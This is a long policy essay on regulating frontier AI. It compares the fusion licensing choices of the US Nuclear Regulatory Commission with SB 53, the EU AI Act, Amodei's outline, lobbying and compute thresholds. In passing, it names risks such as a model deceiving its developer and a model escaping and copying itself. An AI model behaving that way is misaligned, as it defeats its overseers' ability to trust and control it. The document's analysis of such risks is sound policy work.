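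A House draft of June 2026 is closer to the state laws. It would require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were two of the four members of Congress who wrote to the NRC about fusion in 2023 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Federal legislation has largely stalled since the draft, though the Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

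Under SB 53, a developer can release a model even if nobody knows whether it is dangerous. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to wait for permission and would have a commercial reason to resolve the doubt. This difference matters most for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model, which a regulator cannot recall once thousands of people have downloaded them.

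The main obstacle is the lack of agreed tests. Regulators can time an evacuation, but they have no comparable test for whether a model will deceive its developer months later. A licence to train a model would be even harder to judge than one to release it, because the applicant would have to predict the abilities of a model that did not exist yet. A regulator could inspect the model at intervals during training and decide each time whether the run may continue. This would require far more technical staff than a radiation office needs to license a fusion machine, and they would have to work at the developer's pace.

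### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed something between disclosure and full licensing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for legislation:

1. risk assessment requirements;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models without people;
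5. pacing the frontier of AI.

The first resembles what California and the EU already require. The second and third would supply the verification that SB 53 lacks. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The outline would also let the government block risky training, a power that no law described here provides. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. In an earlier essay, he compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed high safety standards.

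The most unusual element is the speed limit, under which a company that developed a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of the company's research for about half the time until its successor arrived, compared with about 8 percent for a 14-day wait.

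A fixed wait is easier to administer than a licence because nobody has to certify that the model is safe. An embedded evaluator could check whether researchers were using the model before the wait ended. But the law would have to define how much stronger a model must be to trigger the wait, and a company could avoid it by making a series of small improvements, each just below the threshold. Metal-on-metal hip implants moved away from earlier designs through similarly small changes. The wait would also achieve little unless someone used it to test the model and had the power to extend it if the results were bad.

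### Regulating the company instead of the model

Lawmakers also have to decide what makes a developer subject to a bespoke regime. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that it should be a characteristic of the company, such as its spending, rather than of a model or its use. Ball later joined the White House's science policy office and then OpenAI.

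They reject regulation by use for two reasons. A model's tendency to deceive arises in training, where the user can neither see nor correct it. Rules on use can also apply very widely. Under a Texas bill from 2025, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

Their first objection to regulating models is that the threshold, training compute (the number of operations used in training), is only a rough proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. They think even a better threshold would miss risks that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security systems. A capable agent and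 a model trained on dangerous biological data might each be fairly safe alone but dangerous when used together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give bank regulation as an example of a better approach. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models, runs them on its own systems and has to fend off new attacks.

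The paper's sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year or plans to in the current one. A regulator could then require reports, at regular intervals and before any major decision, on dangerous abilities in anything the company was training, storing or running. Nobody would have to settle whether a modified model counted as a new one. The paper takes no position on how strict the duties should be, so they could be as light as disclosure or as heavy as nuclear oversight.

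SB 53, which passed two months later, partly takes this approach. A developer falls under the law by training a frontier model, and its revenue determines how much of the law applies. The required safety framework also covers company-wide matters such as internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test uses spending instead of revenue, so a start-up that raised $3 billion, spent half of it on training a frontier model and had no sales would meet it. Under SB 53, that start-up would not need a safety framework or risk assessments until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

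Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that with so few frontier developers, evasion would be obvious. This reply is convincing for American companies. The second objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier, whom a spending threshold would miss. They admit they have no very good answer to this and suggest investing in better defences for critical infrastructure.

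Rules for companies are also hard to apply to foreign developers. If a company abroad releases its model's weights, American supervisors cannot question its managers or the thousands of people who download the model. Such rules would work best while a few large firms subject to American law hold the most dangerous capabilities. Even then, the company would be a good basis for deciding who has duties, but a regulator would still need to test a particular model to decide whether to block its release.

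### What scholars take from nuclear safety

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. Most concern arms races, treaties or the first years of the atomic bomb. The review's discussion of domestic safety regulation cites about seven works, and Hatz calls this literature relatively new and quite optimistic. Several of these works also draw lessons from aviation, medicines or finance.

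One of the main lessons is "affirmative safety", the principle that developers must show they keep certain risks below a limit set in advance. Nuclear practice supports placing the burden of proof on developers, but it is less helpful in showing how they could meet it. A reactor's owner can estimate accident rates from decades of equipment records. Frontier developers have no such records for a model escaping and copying itself, and they replace their models before records can build up. An AI regulator could still require developers to demonstrate safety, but for now the evidence would be mostly tests and arguments rather than calculated probabilities.

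Several authors want a single external body with a clear mandate and technical expertise to oversee AI from development to deployment, and cite the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible examples. The gaps in Britain's sectoral approach strengthen the case for this. These authors also recognise that the comparison is imperfect because private companies control AI, the inner workings of models are opaque and safety goals may be ambiguous. Some therefore suggest that private auditors check governance and security while public officials test the models themselves.

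The lesson on incident reporting needs the fewest assumptions, because it depends on learning from accidents that happen rather than predicting them. Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. California's legislators did this in SB 53, but they limited reporting to events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. That excludes many near misses, which nuclear and aviation regulators also learn from. Trout, whom Hatz also reviews, looks to nuclear liability law, which, unlike SB 53, requires cover for accidents.

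Much of this literature is better at generating options than at showing that they would work. Hatz notes that history offers no counterfactuals, so nobody can test how the nuclear industry would have developed under different rules. The review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it can't show how many scholars looked at the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend. Hatz defends the analogy modestly, saying that it gives researchers a vocabulary, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and helps them anticipate what will fail. None of these uses requires AI to resemble a reactor closely. Copying the NRC's licensing system would require that resemblance, and legislators would first have to find an AI equivalent of the dose limit.

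## Who lobbies for which AI category

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on frontier AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026, but supported different measures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress for a law on frontier developers. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which each lab would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

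Investors, governments and campaign groups disagree even more widely:

| Actor | Preferred approach | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bespoke federal law | Testing before release, with most state laws and all liability left in place |
| OpenAI | Bespoke federal law | National rules that replace those of the states |
| Google and Microsoft, in the EU in 2022 | Product rules | High-risk duties for the company that applies a model |
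| Mistral, in the EU in 2023 | Product rules | No binding rules on models themselves |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Existing law on harmful uses | No rules on developing models |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | Product liability | No approval regime, though some transparency and audits |
| State attorneys general | State law | No federal ban on state rules |

### How the EU's separate chapter emerged

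The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems by their intended purpose, which left open whether a general-purpose model should count as high-risk because a customer might use it to screen job applicants. If the model counted as high-risk, the developer would bear the high-risk duties; otherwise, the customer would.

OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act's high-risk category in September 2022, which *TIME* magazine published the following June. A proposed amendment would have made a text or image generator high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. OpenAI thought a duty to disclose AI-generated content was enough. It argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies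 that deliberately applied AI to a high-risk task. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, lobbied for those duties to fall on developers of the underlying models, because customers cannot repair flaws that arise in training.

In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, the member states' governments agreed that high-risk requirements should extend to general-purpose systems, but left the details for later. By June 2023, the European Parliament preferred a separate set of duties for "foundation models". Parliament's approach gave OpenAI the classification it wanted, but also made developers responsible for their models regardless of what customers did with them. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed a letter warning that the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness. Altman had said in May that OpenAI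 might leave Europe if it could not comply, but took this back within days.

Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, also objected to the separate duties. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate products built on models and leave the models alone. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, which nearly derailed the negotiations. The December compromise set some duties for every general-purpose model and more for those with "systemic risk". Two months later, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard the company presented as Europe's alternative to American technology firms.

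The American companies kept their models out of the high-risk class, but Mistral and the three governments failed to keep models free of binding duties. Lobbying only partly explains the American companies' success, because the high-risk procedure was a poor fit for general-purpose models.

### The campaign to stop the clock

The pressure behind the 2026 amendments came largely from companies that use AI or put it in their products. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had influenced the Commission, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The US government was also attacking EU technology regulation and threatening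 tariffs over it.

The companies got part of what they wanted. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, but the duties on general-purpose models began on time. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had opposed the Commission's plans as a rollback of people's rights. They had much less money than the industry. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, put the technology industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025. That figure covers every digital issue, and the share spent on the AI Act is unknown. Apart from the lobbying, the unfinished standards were a practical reason for delay.

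### OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States

OpenAI's position has changed several times since Altman proposed a licensing agency to senators in 2023. In August 2024, it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that Congress should deal with frontier AI. In March 2025, it asked the White House to exempt developers from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Altman told another Senate committee that May that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. While California was debating SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they followed the EU's Code of Practice or had agreements with federal agencies.

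By June 2026, OpenAI was making its own proposal for federal obligations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the proposal covered preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. OpenAI would have gained a single set of rules early, and policymakers would have had to do most of the work of making those rules effective. The November memo, with its requirement for proof of safeguards at each threshold, is closer to Altman's 2023 position, although a memo commits OpenAI to much less than supporting a particular bill would.

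Anthropic has moved more steadily towards stricter rules. It was lukewarm about SB 1047 in 2024, when it concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the company also helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He writes that Anthropic preferred disclosure at that stage because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules modelled on those for aviation. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

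### Investors and campaign money

Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 and has argued that governments should punish harmful uses of AI without regulating its development. Under this approach, prosecutors could charge someone who used a model to commit fraud, but the developer would not need a safety plan. The approach protects the firm's own investments, and the firm says it also protects start-ups, which cannot afford large compliance departments.

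In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that started with more than $100 million in commitments. A rival network that supports tighter regulation, Public First, followed a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

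The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42 percent, on one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. Bores lost in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

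Both networks became more cautious after that. When Sledge analysed the AI committees' direct spending in late October, only 5 percent had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group alleged that doing so broke disclosure rules.

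Most of the Republicans whom AI committees supported lost in the general election, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but that is hard to establish from a few races in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. However, cryptocurrency committees accounted for $170 million of the $250 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, according to a later count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The AI money therefore had its clearest effect in a primary, where it may have helped to defeat the sponsor of a frontier AI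 law that had already been enacted.

### Preemption and the fight over state law

A federal law can serve as a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. If the law were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and developers would have to meet both. If it were a ceiling, New York's deadline would lapse. Congress could also block state rules without writing any federal ones, as the House of Representatives first tried to do.

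| Date | Proposal or action | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House votes to stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order against burdensome state AI laws | Issued, but cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework asks Congress to preempt state laws | No statute |
| June 2026 | House draft combines audits with three years of preemption | Not enacted |
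| September 2026 | Senate draft combines a power to block models with preemption | Not enacted |

President Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, the department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. SB 53 has no general federal statute on frontier AI to conflict with, which is one reason the White House needs Congress. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says the March framework targeted state laws that impose "undue burdens". An executive order in June then set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models.

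The later bills offer more in return. The Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the state laws goes that far. A supporter of strict regulation might reasonably accept that exchange, though states could not then act if the federal government chose not to use its power.

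Anthropic has become less willing to accept federal preemption of state AI laws in exchange for a strong federal law. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that in June the company asked Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one. This implied that it could accept preemption if the federal law were strong enough. In November, Amodei wrote that even a strong federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on frontier safety but sees room for national rules on matters such as content labels and deepfakes.

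Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that legislators had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. None of the proposals to preempt state AI laws had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the new Democratic majorities could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

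### Attorneys general, campaign groups and employees

State attorneys general have been among the most persistent opponents of preemption. In May 2025, forty of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress to oppose the ten-year ban. They have an institutional interest because they enforce the state laws that Congress would displace, but they also receive complaints when a product harms people in their state.

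Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the House draft of June 2026, according to Tech Times. Some critics objected to losing state protections, while a safety group quoted by Roll Call said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A stronger federal law could satisfy the safety group and still leave the unions opposed.

Employees of AI companies have also lobbied on their own. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a particular regulatory category. Whichever category is chosen, a regulator that wanted to slow a training run would need some way to check that developers had complied. Many of the signatories probably own shares in their employers and could lose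 money if development slowed, which makes it harder to dismiss the letter as self-interested. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

### Is Amodei's outline "regulatory capture"?

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the agency that oversees it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, uses the term for rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot. He applied it to Amodei's outline, arguing that the outline would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

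In October, Sacks had criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold.

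A rough calculation supports him on the threshold. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 6.9 million hours

6.9 million hours × $2 ≈ $14 million

A well-funded start-up can afford that. But Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) limits the duties to developers that pass the compute threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial condition makes a large difference for the hypothetical companies below.

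| Company | Largest training run | Finances per year | Covered by compute alone? | Covered by Anthropic's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a small hospital model | 10²³ | $5 million revenue | No | No |
| Start-up with its own language model | 3 × 10²⁵ | $40 million revenue, $200 million research | Yes | No |
| New laboratory without sales | 10²⁶ | $1.5 billion research | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier developer | 10²⁷ | $20 billion revenue | Yes | Yes |

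Sacks's objection would be sound against a bill that used compute alone, but it is much weaker against the June framework, which would exempt nearly all the small models he wants to protect. The House draft has a lower financial threshold, placing developers of frontier models in its first tier once their revenue passes $50 million. Fernandez told WIRED it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching Anthropic's threshold, although the magazine wrote that a handful of promising ones might do so before long.

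Those few would feel the fixed costs most. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 percent of a company's revenue at $500 million, but only 0.1 percent at $20 billion. Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026) summarises a paper by Mingdong He that reports a similar pattern under the EU's data protection law, where compliance costs fall as companies get larger. The paper distinguishes rules that prohibit conduct from rules that require permission to operate, and argues that frontier AI research does not justify the second kind. But the data protection law covers businesses of almost every size, so its record is a better guide to a compute-only rule than to one that starts at $500 million in revenue.

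Safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, VandeHei and Allen note, especially if people can download and customise them with few safeguards. A bill that fully met Sacks's objection by exempting small developers would leave those models unregulated.

Sacks is also suspicious of what the companies want in return. In his first essay, in September, Amodei suggested an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety and coordinate a slowdown. Sacks replied that companies already had to make their products safe and should not bargain for antitrust or liability exemptions, Bloomberg reported. The antitrust complaint has some force, because companies that may agree to slow down together might also limit competition. On liability, however, Amodei writes in his November essay that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued.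 He does describe liability in terms of a failure to take reasonable care, which is easier on developers than the EU's rule that a victim need not prove carelessness.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability would spare small companies most upfront compliance costs, but victims would bear any losses that a bankrupt developer could not pay. Sacks accepts some transparency and auditing if the auditors are truly independent, so he and Amodei agree on more than the phrase "regulatory capture" suggests.

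Some people who want regulation raise a different objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company had to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model in research, a company three months ahead could stay three months ahead. Anthropic's voluntary delays, however, put it at a disadvantage, because competitors can use the time to catch up. The company could gain from its proposal and still be right about the risk. The sensible safeguard is for legislators to get advice on the thresholds from people with no stake in any developer.

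### A divided industry

By the time the NRC chose a regulatory category for fusion, developers had united behind one with lighter rules. But the AI companies with the most expertise disagree publicly, so a legislator who hears from OpenAI that state laws should give way to a federal standard can ask Anthropic for the opposing argument.

That division makes it harder for any one company to choose its own category, but no decision has followed. The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law by December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Political reluctance is another obstacle. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, even with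 Altman and Elon Musk supporting Amodei's call for a slowdown.

State regulators of radioactive materials supported the fusion companies because the accelerator category let states keep their jurisdiction. In AI, by contrast, many of the companies want Congress to take jurisdiction away from the states, so state attorneys general now oppose them.

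## How a technology is moved to a stricter category

If legislators settle the dispute over frontier AI in 2027, they will write their law around that year's models, much as the NRC's commissioners chose the accelerator category with the fusion machines of 2023 in mind. If the technology later becomes more dangerous, someone has to notice and have the power to respond. Lawmakers can set a numerical threshold that triggers stricter duties, let the regulator add conditions, require someone to report new hazards, or schedule regular reviews. They can also pass another law.

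### The 2023 instruction on more hazardous fusion designs

Licence conditions are the quickest of these tools, because a regulator can add one without waiting for a new rule. But a condition can't change who regulates the plant or subject it to the statutory requirements for reactors. Each Agreement State also sets its own conditions, so similar plants could end up with different ones.

The commissioners instructed the NRC staff on how to respond to hazards that conditions might not handle. As Clark recorded in April 2023, the staff should notify the Commission and recommend action if they determine, "in consultation with the Agreement States", that an anticipated design has hazards "sufficiently beyond those of near-term fusion technologies". The wording closely follows Crowell's vote sheet but omits a useful part. Crowell wanted action "as needed to adequately protect public health and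 safety", or where a design might matter for national defence. The Commission's version stops at "as needed". The missing words resemble the Atomic Energy Act's test for the reactor class, so they would have given the staff a standard for judging designs.

Neither version defines "sufficiently", and the baseline has changed. In 2023 the staff took "near-term" to mean systems that developers were considering deploying through the 2030s, according to AIP's *Split of Fusion Regulation from Fission Codified by New Law*. The 2026 proposed rule instead uses its five characteristics as the baseline, including a low accident dose.

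Suppose a company plans a plant for 2042 with 4 kilograms of tritium, as much as ITER and at least four times what American developers now expect to hold. Its engineers divide the tritium between separate vaults and calculate that the worst credible accident would give someone offsite a dose of 0.8 rem. The plant's date and tritium stock put it well beyond near-term. But it still fits the 2026 description of a near-term machine if it also has the other four characteristics, so the staff could defend either classification.

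They would also have to hear about the plant. In the NRC's central projection, states receive 137 of the 147 applications expected by 2045, an average of fewer than four per Agreement State. An official who has seen only two fusion applications may not recognise that the third is unusual, and the instruction doesn't require a state to report an unusual design.

The NRC would probably still learn about a new plant, because fusion companies publicise their plans to attract investors. It is more likely to miss gradual change at an existing one. A plant could raise its tritium limit from 500 grams to 4 kilograms by doubling it three times through licence amendments. The state might judge each increase against the previous limit, and the NRC staff would never have a new design to assess.

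### How far the 2024 statute limits reclassification

If the staff did warn them, the commissioners could not simply reverse the 2023 decision, because Congress added to the definition of byproduct material in the ADVANCE Act and the NRC can't undo that addition by rule.

That addition covers only the radioactive material. A fission reactor also makes byproduct material, yet the reactor itself is classed as a utilization facility, so the commissioners could apparently still move a particularly hazardous fusion machine into that class.

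A developer would probably sue if the NRC moved fusion machines to a stricter category. It could argue that Congress passed an Act that treats fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator and endorses the NRC's earlier choice of category. The NRC could reply that the same Act kept fusion machines among the "advanced nuclear reactors" in the 2019 statute. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the result is hard to predict.

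The NRC would also have to decide how to regulate plants already running. According to Foley & Lardner's *From Patchwork to Framework*, under the 2026 proposal a machine that a state has already licensed would stay under that state's oversight for as long as the state has authority over that type of byproduct material.

Congress could remove these doubts with a new law. It passed the ADVANCE Act only 15 months after the commissioners' decision, but the developers wanted that law. They would oppose a bill to move fusion into a stricter category, and the states probably would too. Such a bill might have few organised supporters until after an accident.

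### Criteria written in advance

The criteria that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards requested in 2022 would have depended on the activation products and active tritium that a plant was expected to contain. Those amounts depend on the plant's power and on how many neutrons its structure absorbs over time. The staff could have started from two Department of Energy standards, one on fusion safety and one that sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. According to the committee, a facility in the second of the department's hazard categories would hold between 1.6 and 30 grams of tritium. The limit that the committee suggested for Part 30 is within that range.

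State officials could apply criteria like these more easily than the word "sufficiently". A licence already sets the maximum quantity of each radioactive substance, so an official could compare that maximum with the limit and would notice when a series of amendments raised it above the limit.

The drawback is that nobody knew enough in 2022 to choose the numbers well. The committee wrote that the lack of operating experience and detailed designs made it hard to settle a complete framework. A limit on tritium also does not account for how well a plant contains it. Crowell had objected that such criteria would create uncertainty for developers.

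The NRC could avoid most of that uncertainty by using a numerical threshold only to trigger a report. A state would have to tell the NRC when it received an application for more than, say, a kilogram of tritium, and the plant would keep its category during the NRC staff's review. The NRC would then not depend on state officials to judge what is unusual.

### Counting the operations in a training run

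For frontier AI, legislators have used a number as the main trigger: 10²⁵ training operations for the EU's systemic-risk duties and 10²⁶ for California's SB 53. Developers can estimate a model's total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count.)

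Take a model that uses all of its 1 trillion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

This is nine times the EU's threshold and just below California's. But the developer then trains the model further, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. The California Department of Technology explains that the state's definition includes this further training. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that this further training took up 10 to 20 percent of all training compute. At 20 percent, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶, and California's law covers the model. At 10 percent, the total is exactly 10²⁶, and the law does not cover the model because it applies only above that figure.

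The main advantage of this trigger is that a developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will meet it. Nobody has to test the model or agree on what makes it dangerous.

### What a compute threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public training data and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019, and the requirement nearly halved each year.

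At that rate, a company in 2028 could match a 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.5 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold. This is only an illustration, because Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of that threshold, and efficiency may improve at a different rate for frontier models.

Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses once it is in service. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have more time to work on an answer. A customer could give a model a hundred times as much computation per question and perhaps get the performance of a much larger one, without changing the amount of computation used to train it.

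A developer could also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model that stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should be covered because of its origin, and whether the answer should change if people did much of the work. California's definition covers modifications of an earlier model, but a new model built to a better design isn't obviously a modification.

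Training data raises a similar problem, because a large model can generate a smaller one's training examples. The AI Act's recitals include the computation used to generate such data in the smaller model's training total. California's definition doesn't mention this computation, so the same small model might be classified differently in the EU and California.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that more models could cross it as computing technology advances and investment continues. Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary models, but also more of the efficient and dangerous ones, while lowering it would cover more of both. California's revenue test limits the excess breadth, since most duties fall only on large companies, but it does not address powerful small models.

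### METR's analysis of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and developers calculate it after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. A lower loss means better predictions regardless of how much computation the developer used, so pretraining loss captures efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses.

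OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, models improve as much on this measure in two months as they used to in 14. If a regulator reviewed its threshold once a year, the threshold would become much more outdated between reviews than before.

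The acceleration may not last. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, some of the jump is OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

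If OpenAI's models reached a lower loss through better methods rather than more computation, a compute threshold would not capture the improvement. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, and therefore considers loss a better basis for limits than compute alone.

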